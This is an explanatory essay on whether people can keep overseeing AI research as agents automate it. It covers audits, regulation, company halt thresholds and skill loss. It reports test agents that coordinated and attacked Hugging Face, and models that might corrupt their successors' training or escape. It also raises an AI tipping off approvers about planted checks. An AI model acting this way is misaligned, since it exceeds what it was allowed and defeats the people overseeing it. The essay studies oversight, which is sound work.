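Automation could narrow the gap in one way because agents leave far more written evidence than human colleagues do. But there can quickly be more evidence than people can read. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

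For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. If all three had read for eight hours each day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), they said they had needed AI to analyse the material.

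People can check an AI system's reading by reading a random sample themselves. If they read 300 of 70,000 items and find no sign of a particular kind of misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in at most about 1% of the items. That rules out common misbehaviour, but 1% of 70,000 is still 700 items. To find something rare, investigators need software to select items for them to read, and they can't easily tell what it has missed.

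### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026, 22 researchers warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) that automating AI research could lead to a loss of oversight and control. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. InfoCom notes that they signed in a personal capacity. Alan Chan also led the work on the 14 metrics, published in March, which presented the effect on oversight as uncertain. The later paper gives a stronger warning, mainly because of what a sudden acceleration would do.

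The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The feedback loop between better AI and faster research could drive it, but improvements also tend to become harder to find. The quantity *r* measures the balance between these two effects. After full automation, progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research up, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

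At that speed, the argument from volume becomes much more serious. During a four-week safety review, the field would advance as much as it now does in nine months. Chan, Winter and colleagues also calculate that, once AI systems match top researchers at about today's running costs, one developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. A company with 5,000 human researchers would then have at least 200 artificial ones per human.

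The paper describes two ways people could lose oversight as they withdraw from the work. People would have fewer opportunities to notice problems, and they would gradually lose the expertise to recognise and fix them. AI overseers might compensate, but the paper describes this as an unsolved problem and reports that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Without enough oversight, a model with aims its developers didn't intend could corrupt its successor's training or escape from the environment it is supposed to work in. InfoCom reports that Dawn Song, a co-author at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people already need AI to monitor agents because human capacity is inadequate.

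An explosion is much less certain than these consequences would be if one occurred. The estimates of *r* come from limited data and simplified models. Experiments may need more computing power than companies can supply, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a frontier model can take three months or more. The training time also helps oversight, because it gives people a fixed period to examine the plans for the next model. However, developers can improve an existing model through repeated post-training, which may involve much shorter waits.

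Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also speed up safety research, and that systems might become superhuman in a few fields long before they become superhuman in general, which would give people more time to respond. Their passage on oversight is short, and its main example is the Hugging Face incident. It does not measure the oversight gap or whether it has grown at any company.

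They therefore first ask governments to collect information, including how companies supervise AI systems in important research decisions and how often those systems cause incidents. They also suggest independent checks, which overlap with proposals to place evaluators inside the companies. Developers use new systems internally before releasing them, and existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover that use or don't specify what companies must measure. A developer could automate much of its research and fall well behind in checking it before anyone outside the company found out.

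## Whether people can oversee work they did not do

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a bad change if they don't understand it, and understanding a change can mean several things. Suppose an agent rewrites the software that ranks candidate image classifiers, and one engineer is responsible for the new version.

- The engineer may know that it passed its tests. For example, it ranked 50 old candidates in the right order.
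- The engineer may know how it works, and can explain how it computes a score and what it does with a network whose training crashed.
- The engineer may be able to notice when it is wrong. If a network with only 1,300 weights comes out on top, they suspect a fault.

People can have one of these without the others. A doctor who knows nothing about neural networks would soon notice that a tumour detector had never reported a tumour. An engineer who could explain every layer of that detector might miss the problem if they looked only at its 99% accuracy.

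To oversee work, a person must at least be able to notice when something is wrong with it. Finding the cause, and working out which earlier results it affected, usually also requires knowing how the system works. Passing tests can substitute for noticing faults and for knowing the system only where somebody anticipated what might go wrong. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and for what purpose. A manager deciding whether to delay a release, for example, has to know how much harm a fault could do, but can leave the code to a colleague.

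### Bainbridge's ironies

The concern that automation weakens these abilities is over forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. By an irony she meant a result opposite to what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe it as a solution that increases the problem. Her main argument has five steps:

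1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators.
2. The rest includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. A failure calls for unusual actions, so taking over requires more skill than running the plant normally.
4. People keep that skill only by using it, and automation has removed the ordinary work in which they used it.
5. So automation demands more of operators while preparing them less well.

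Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly check those decisions one by one, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

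The first premise fits AI research fairly well. Agents have taken over much of the engineering, while people still choose research directions and judge results. Researchers get regular practice at both, unlike people whose duties arise only in rare emergencies. But they lose practice in writing and repairing code, which may affect their judgement too, because someone who has written a data loader by hand knows how data loaders tend to fail.

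There are signs of this loss inside the companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and the employee realises they have lost track of what they were doing. This closely resembles the experience of Bainbridge's operator taking over a plant in trouble. Two people's remarks don't show how common the experience is, however.

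AI researchers usually have more time to respond than plant operators. Bainbridge noted that some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to take over suddenly cannot do this. A research team can normally stop a training run, spend a day reading and restart from a saved state. This takes time and computing power, but Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap.

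The harder problem in research is knowing that something needs to be stopped. Bainbridge warned that automatic controls can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. A coding agent can similarly hide a problem by filling in missing data with plausible values. The program then runs without an error, and the team draws its conclusions from the result.

Bainbridge's argument also applies to the next generation of staff. The people watching the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. Today's senior AI researchers learned to program before agents could do it for them, but the people joining them now may learn differently.

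### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short coding tasks and could use instructions and web search. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write correct code for both tasks on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library and on reading and finding errors in code that uses it.

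The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about three quarters of a standard deviation (*p* = 0.01). The paper describes this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors taught people how the library works.

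Among participants with AI, those who asked about concepts or wanted explanations with their code averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, depending on their approach. Those who mostly had the assistant write or repair the code averaged 24% to 39%. But these groups contained only two to seven people each, and because participants chose their own approach, the more capable programmers may have just asked better questions.

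Over half the participants had programmed for at least seven years, so the experiment tested experienced people learning something new. It can't show whether experts lose skills they already have. It also lasted about an hour, and the participants had little reason to remember anything, since they received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. Someone responsible for a costly training run would probably be more attentive. On the other hand, a chat assistant at least requires people to ask questions and copy in the answers. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which require even less from people, to reduce learning further.

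The experiment may still be relevant to experts, because every program an agent writes is new to the person who has to approve it. Even a senior engineer who knows how such programs generally fail has to learn how each one works.

### Directing an agent without knowing how to program

Data on everyday use look more encouraging. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. AI models read the transcripts and estimated each user's occupation, their expertise in the task and whether they achieved what they wanted. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

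"Verified success" in the table means the session appeared to succeed and left firm evidence, such as passing tests or code saved to the project.

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Produced code; user in a software occupation | 34% | 89% |
| Produced code; user in another occupation | 29% | 88% |
| User a novice at the task | 15% | 77% |
| User intermediate to expert at the task | 28% to 33% | 91% to 92% |

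Success depended heavily on knowledge of the task and little on a background in programming. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant can count as an expert even if they have never used Python, because they specify exactly which rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

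However, the study measures success at the end of a session, and Anthropic could not observe what happened to the code later. If the accountant's script also ignored payments in foreign currencies, and nobody thought to check, the session would still count as a success. A session that goes well may also make the user look more expert, because the expertise ratings depend in part on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user.

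The two studies are compatible. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes the skill people already have, which usage data reflect, from the formation of new skill, which experiments can measure. The accountant learned accounting before Claude Code existed. The data can't show whether someone who learned accounting by delegating it to an agent would have caught the same mistake.

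The example is also less reassuring for AI research, where the subject and the software are hard to separate. An accountant can check a total against the bank statement, but a researcher who sees an unexpectedly good result often has to know how the training code works to judge whether the result is plausible.

### A minimum level of understanding

In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that people need a minimum level of understanding to oversee work meaningfully, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. People below it still have the authority to approve or reject work, but can't use that authority sensibly. To stay above it, they must be able to verify results, reconstruct what happened after a failure and recognise when a system is operating outside its limits. They don't need to be able to do the work by hand. For example, a developer can forget the details of a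 programming language but must still be able to reason about how a program might fail.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to break down abruptly when people's understanding falls too far. The AI makes up for gaps in people's knowledge until it fails, and then they suddenly have to work out which assumption was wrong. The danger remains even with more accurate AI, because when failures are rarer, people get less practice and fewer warnings that their knowledge is slipping.

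A gradual loss of understanding could have a sudden effect. Suppose, for example, that tracing a fault takes five steps and a person has to get all of them right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of tracing the fault |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |

The chance declines steeply but never drops suddenly to zero. If real oversight behaves like this, the threshold depends partly on how often people decide they can accept failure.

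Lin and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a curve that falls below a line, but the threshold has no single value because it depends on the person's role and field. A company could estimate it for one job by planting known faults in AI-written work and asking staff to find and explain them without AI. It could then compare people who delegate a lot with people who delegate little. This would measure only how well they find the kinds of fault the testers thought of. Bainbridge pointed out the same limit in training simulators, which can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about. She recommended teaching general strategies for dealing with the unexpected, but it is hard to test whether they would work.

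### Examining the people responsible

In their October 2026 paper on comprehension audits, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose that auditors examine people on particular pieces of work, rather than trying to find a general threshold. Ideally, the auditors would come from outside the company and have access to its code and records. Each audit covers one "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted its results is answerable for all of it.

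The auditors first study the contribution without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, which is similar to a doctoral oral examination. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. Nobody has to know everything, but each important aspect needs at least one person present who can explain it. The required depth has three tiers.

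| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour |

In the last tier, contributors need to know no more than the rest of the industry does.

If a team fails, the company must pause work on the contribution and hold back anything that depends on it, even from internal use, until the team shows it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

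Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional team whose software trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. People have reviewed every change, and all the tests pass. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the software ignores any run that ends early. But a colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore be chosen as the best. Nobody present knows whether that has already happened, and the team fails.

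In their other example, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test and discards the first result without a good reason. This team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer can describe what they did and admits they can't justify it. A pass therefore means people understand their work, even if the work is flawed.

The auditors would check only a sample. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If only one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 in the first case.

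The method has no track record yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. The auditors might address this by also examining a few people on work they had no part in. If those people passed too, the questions would be too easy.

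### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code. They studied 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI, and counted the comments that human reviewers wrote on specific lines of each change. Their main measure is the number of comments per 1,000 lines. The other two rows of this table are calculated from their monthly figures.

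| | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, which Bodkin and colleagues think suggests reduced attention. But most of the fall comes from the changes getting longer, since comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Changes with detected AI use received as many comments each as the others. If the extra lines contain important logic, each line is getting much less scrutiny, but the fall is weaker evidence of reduced attention if many of them are in automatically generated files, which the study also counted.

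Review declined most for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these changes in early 2024, but only 20% by June 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, the share in June 2026 was still 44%. Much of the decline therefore comes from a shift in the mix of projects producing the changes.

A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and colleagues may discuss a change in a meeting rather than in comments. The study detects AI use only when it leaves a trace, such as a signature in the project's records, so the middle column probably includes a lot of AI-written code. The frontier companies' private code may also follow a different pattern. Even a perfect count of comments would measure only how much reviewers wrote, and a reviewer can write ten comments about variable names without understanding what the program does.

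### When people could safely know less

People could safely stop reading AI-written code, as programmers stopped reading compiled machine code, if their instructions settled everything that mattered about the result and AI followed them as reliably as a compiler does. "Sort this list" comes close, because it completely defines a correct answer and a short program can check it. But "Improve the training recipe" leaves nearly every choice to the agent, and someone who reads only the instruction can't know which choices it made. Compilers also have specialists who read machine code and can trace a fault to its source. An equivalent for AI would need people who can explain why a model wrote what it did. The proposed audits require the least in this area because the field can't yet provide such explanations reliably.

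The fuller records that agents leave could replace first-hand knowledge if the records were accurate and people could find the relevant part and knew enough to interpret it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* treats a stored answer as a resource that contributes to a group's understanding only if members can connect it to what they know. More detail may make this harder. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that people given more explanation than they can process may give up and rely on intuition, or follow the AI blindly. Records are most useful once somebody suspects a problem. In the example of the crashed runs, the code was a complete and accurate record of what the software did, but the team hadn't read the part that mattered.

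People could also ask AI to explain the work. Shen and Tamkin's results give this some support, since participants who asked for explanations did well on the quiz. But the explanation has to be correct, people need a way to check it that doesn't depend on the same AI, and they have to absorb enough of it to use later. Lin and colleagues argue that someone who has read a rationale may not be able to reconstruct it under pressure. A company could test this by having engineers predict what a program will do in a case the explanation didn't mention, and then running the program. If an engineer expected a crashed run to drop out of the ranking and it came first instead, they would know they had more to learn before approving the software.

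## Rules that require human involvement

Rules and proposals for automated AI development include four kinds of requirement: a person's approval, a person's understanding, disclosure of how far a company has automated its research, and a halt when a system reaches a set threshold. A company could comply with most of them without anyone exercising judgement. For example, a law can make an engineer sign a form before a new training recipe goes into use, but making the engineer think about the recipe first is much harder.

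| Demand | Example | Compliance without judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists | An employee approves every request unread |
| Understanding | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | The system has good monitoring tools, but the person assigned to it ignores them |
| Disclosure | California's law on frontier AI | An AI system compiles the reports and nobody acts on them |
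| A halt | OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | Software stops training at a preset limit |

### Approval

In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing agreed on a list of red lines, which has no legal force. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's top computer scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities".

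The Würzburg laboratory's pipeline for small vision networks is a useful test of the wording. After every 50 successful training runs, the software fine-tunes the language model that designs the networks, so on a literal reading it improves itself. If the person who started the run thereby approved every later round of fine-tuning, the rule permits almost anything, even a run that might produce ten generations of successors, because somebody starts every run. If starting the run doesn't count as approval, the laboratory needs a person to approve each round. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the statement also requires assistance, and the pipeline fine-tunes itself without any.

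So the red line, read literally, forbids a system that designs image classifiers, because the phrase "improve itself" sets no minimum size for the improvement. The second sentence doesn't forbid it, since an image classifier is far less capable than the language model that designed it. The scientists were concerned with catastrophic risks and probably didn't have such pipelines in mind.

A narrower version could borrow from the EU's AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The red line might then be that no AI system should train or modify a general-purpose model to match or exceed the most advanced ones unless a named person has examined and approved that particular change. This would exclude the classifiers, which are not general-purpose,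 and the 7-billion-weight language model, which is far less capable than the most advanced models. It would also make clear that one approval at the start is not enough, because each such change would need its own.

The narrower wording also has gaps. Because the most advanced models keep improving, the rule would stop covering a system that could design its own successors once competitors overtook it, even though it could still design them. The rule could also miss an agent that improved its instructions and tools without changing the model, much as the "meta agent" in Amazon's post-training system did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some respondents doubted that an effective red line could be defined for it, and one thought that making the line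 more concrete would make it less relevant to the danger.

Governments have used similar language without adopting the rule. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU expressed concern about systems that could evade human oversight or act "without explicit human approval or permission", as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. They promised to agree on thresholds for severe risks but did not require human approval.

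Someone who carefully checks 200 networks before approving them and someone who approves them without opening a file both satisfy an approval rule. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, who proposed the comprehension audits, call approval without comprehension "meaningless". That goes a little too far, because a named approver can't later claim that nobody knew about a change, and requiring a signature prevents an agent from putting a model into use on its own. The three researchers themselves cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But for a signature to have that effect, the approver would have to face some personal consequence, and an approver with hundreds of requests a day might still have no time to check them.

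### Understanding

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring understanding by law. It applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The recruiter who oversees the screening software, for example, must be able to:

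- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a computer's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its decisions;
- stop it safely.

These duties concern the people who use the finished product. If agents wrote the screening software and nobody at the developer understood the code, the developer could still comply by giving recruiters clear explanations and a stop button. The article requires only that the system enable people to understand it "as appropriate and proportionate". Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

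The article requires a specific human check only when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Both people may still confirm a wrong match if they trust the software too much.

None of these rules apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and, according to The National Law Review, moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

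The Act regulates products, so it has little to do with development. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the Act doesn't cover research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market. This makes sense for screening software, which can't reject a job applicant until somebody uses it. It makes less sense for research agents, which can do harm before release, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did during a test.

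It is debatable whether the Act covers an agent that a company uses only in its own laboratory. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use, which suggests that it does. But the Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That exemption might cover an agent built only to run training experiments, but it is unlikely to cover a coding agent that the company also sells to banks.

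Other industries test what people know. Bodkin and colleagues cite nuclear operators and pharmaceutical manufacturers, but point out that established theory explains the plants and processes those people run. AI lacks such a theory, so an examiner would often have no agreed answer to mark against. Existing certification for AI companies avoids this problem because it covers procedures instead. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The certification establishes that management processes exist but doesn't cover whether staff understand their work.

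### Who is responsible for a network that nobody designed

Under the AI Act, automating a network's design doesn't free a company of responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The definition doesn't depend on how the network was designed, so a company that ran an automated pipeline and sold the resulting network under its own name would be its provider, just as if its engineers had designed it by hand.

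The definition also covers systems built with another company's tools. If a hospital supplier uses another company's coding agent to produce a tumour detector and sells it under its own brand, the supplier is the detector's provider because it had the system developed. The agent's maker may have separate duties for the agent. The agent can't be a provider because it is neither a person nor an organisation.

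Releasing a system for free doesn't remove the responsibility either, which could matter for pipelines that publish their results automatically. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that ordinary scientific publication can bring researchers under the Act far more often than they realise. A laboratory whose software adds accepted networks to a public collection might therefore take on legal duties when no one is supervising it. The laboratory would have some defence, because the Act's definition of making a system available requires this to happen "in the course of a commercial activity".

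This kind of responsibility guarantees that there is somebody to fine or sue, but not that anyone looked at the network before it went on sale. It may encourage people to look if they expect to pay for mistakes and somebody can trace the harm to the network.

### Disclosure and outside checks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally and from models that circumvent oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, by default every three months. The law therefore covers research agents that are only used internally.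 It doesn't require developers to report what share of their research they have automated or to undergo independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

In Europe, the details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter. Providers that don't sign the code must show the EU's AI Office that they comply with the AI Act in some other way, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. CSET, the Georgetown research group, says signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control. A company safety framework hosted by METR (2025) uses the same category and includes in it a model's "autonomously creating or improving AI models". Automated research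 therefore counts as a possible source of risk, but this does not by itself require providers to report how much of it takes place.

The code also calls for independent evaluators to test models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, describes two exemptions. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could become important if automation speeds up development, because there may be too few qualified evaluators for the number of new models.

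In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An evaluator inside the company can ask why a team discarded a result, which someone who tests only the finished model can't do. But oversight includes control as well as understanding, and an evaluator with no power to stop anything has only understanding. Independence matters too. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol as an outside organization, but OpenAI had to approve the post about the evaluation before publication.

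On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court.

In their September warning about an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues ask governments to supervise AI companies through embedded auditors. They also want companies to be required to report how far they have automated research, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions. The spending reports would be useful because a company might claim that automation had freed its staff to work on safety, and its budget would show whether it had also moved computing power to safety work.

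A company could meet all these reporting duties without any of its staff thinking about what the reports contain. Claude models already produce the ratings behind Anthropic's automation index, and software could fill in a quarterly form just as easily. Whoever reads the reports would have to supply the judgement, and governments differ greatly in how many readers they can afford. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the American government's centre for AI standards receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI.

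### Britain's proposals

The AI Security Institute does not plan to impose requirements itself. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, it offers to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards. It thinks recent progress has outpaced several existing methods of managing risk, especially now that risks arise during development.

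On 30 November, AISI published its primer for governments and the public on how companies use AI to build AI. It discusses what developers could do and what evidence would help outsiders keep track. It warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safety measures. It also notes that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. A test of the finished model would therefore come late, because the model might already have contributed to its successor.

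On the same day, AISI released *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Its directors see "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Inc. Russia reports that AISI intends to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. At present, developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits.

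Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists his four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. None of these principles specifies a point where development must stop.

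### Halting at a threshold

The rules that do set such a point come mostly from the companies, which revise these documents often. The table therefore gives the year of each version.

| Company and version | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, 2025, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research: either an agent better than any human research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
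| Anthropic, 2025 | Ability to fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company | Stronger security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Ability to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

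Most of these consequences concern security, which is reasonable because research agents have access to a company's most sensitive code and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems. But keeping intruders out doesn't ensure that the company's own staff understand what the agents do. OpenAI determined in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached "High". If the 2025 wording still applied, this required the company to protect the model better but didn't require anyone to supervise its research more closely.

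OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a halt, but part of its definition could be met only after a delay. That part requires new generations to arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for example four weeks, for "several months". If that means three months, about three new generations would appear before OpenAI could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The other part, an agent better than any human scientist, could apply sooner, but the people deciding whether an agent was that good would work for the company that had to stop.

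Google's threshold has a different weakness. Because it depends on the absence of people, it would miss a team that had automated everything except one weekly decision, even though the team's research might be going many times faster. A threshold based on speed would catch this case.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped this pledge and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone gives the lead to less careful ones. One objection is that if every company adopted the same condition, nobody would pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

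The Los Angeles Times reported that, by September, Anthropic's position was that it would slow down or temporarily pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same. Even without such an agreement, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay the next stage of development of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety.

A halt is the only demand that can work without human judgement at the time. Software can stop a training run at a preset amount of computing whether or not anyone is paying attention. Bodkin and colleagues mention recent proposals of this type, including caps on the computing power used for capabilities research and a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for its own research. People still have to use judgement when they choose the limit and when they decide whether to resume. If a company resumed automatically after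 six weeks, the halt would have delayed its work without teaching it anything.

### Cost, competition and checking

People need time to understand and approve research, and if research speeds up, each week of delay holds back more work. Paying reviewers is probably a smaller problem. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's use of agents in September, at the prices outside customers pay, was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. A company that can afford this can afford more reviewers. But it may not find enough people who understand the work, and it will want those same people for research. Checking only a random sample would reduce the burden, and limiting the rules to the largest developers, as California does, spares small laboratories.

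Competition raises an objection that is harder to answer, because a rule that binds only some developers may shift research to the others. Trump has dismissed international guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a priority. One reply is that conditional promises still have some value. If two companies each promise to pause once the other verifiably does, neither will move first, but a single agreement with reliable verification would commit both. Another reply, from Christiano and Wiblin (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is that waiting to slow down is also risky. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to brake later when it matters. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and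 as easily as they can. People who think the risk is far smaller will find slowing down much harder to justify.

All such agreements depend on checking compliance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems won't cross the red lines. It also suggests making market access conditional on compliance. Some promises are fairly easy to check, because a large training run needs a lot of hardware and electricity, and an approval leaves a record. However, a company could divide a large run into smaller ones or fill in the approvals afterwards.

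An inspector could test for judgement, which leaves no such record, by hiding bad networks among those awaiting approval. If ten were hidden among 200, someone who approves everything unread would let all ten through. Someone who recognises a bad network 80% of the time would almost certainly stop several, and even someone who recognises only one in five would have an 89% chance of stopping at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The company would need to keep the planted networks out of its products, and the staff must not know which ones they are. If an AI system learned to spot the planted networks and warned the approver, the test would measure the AI system instead of the person.
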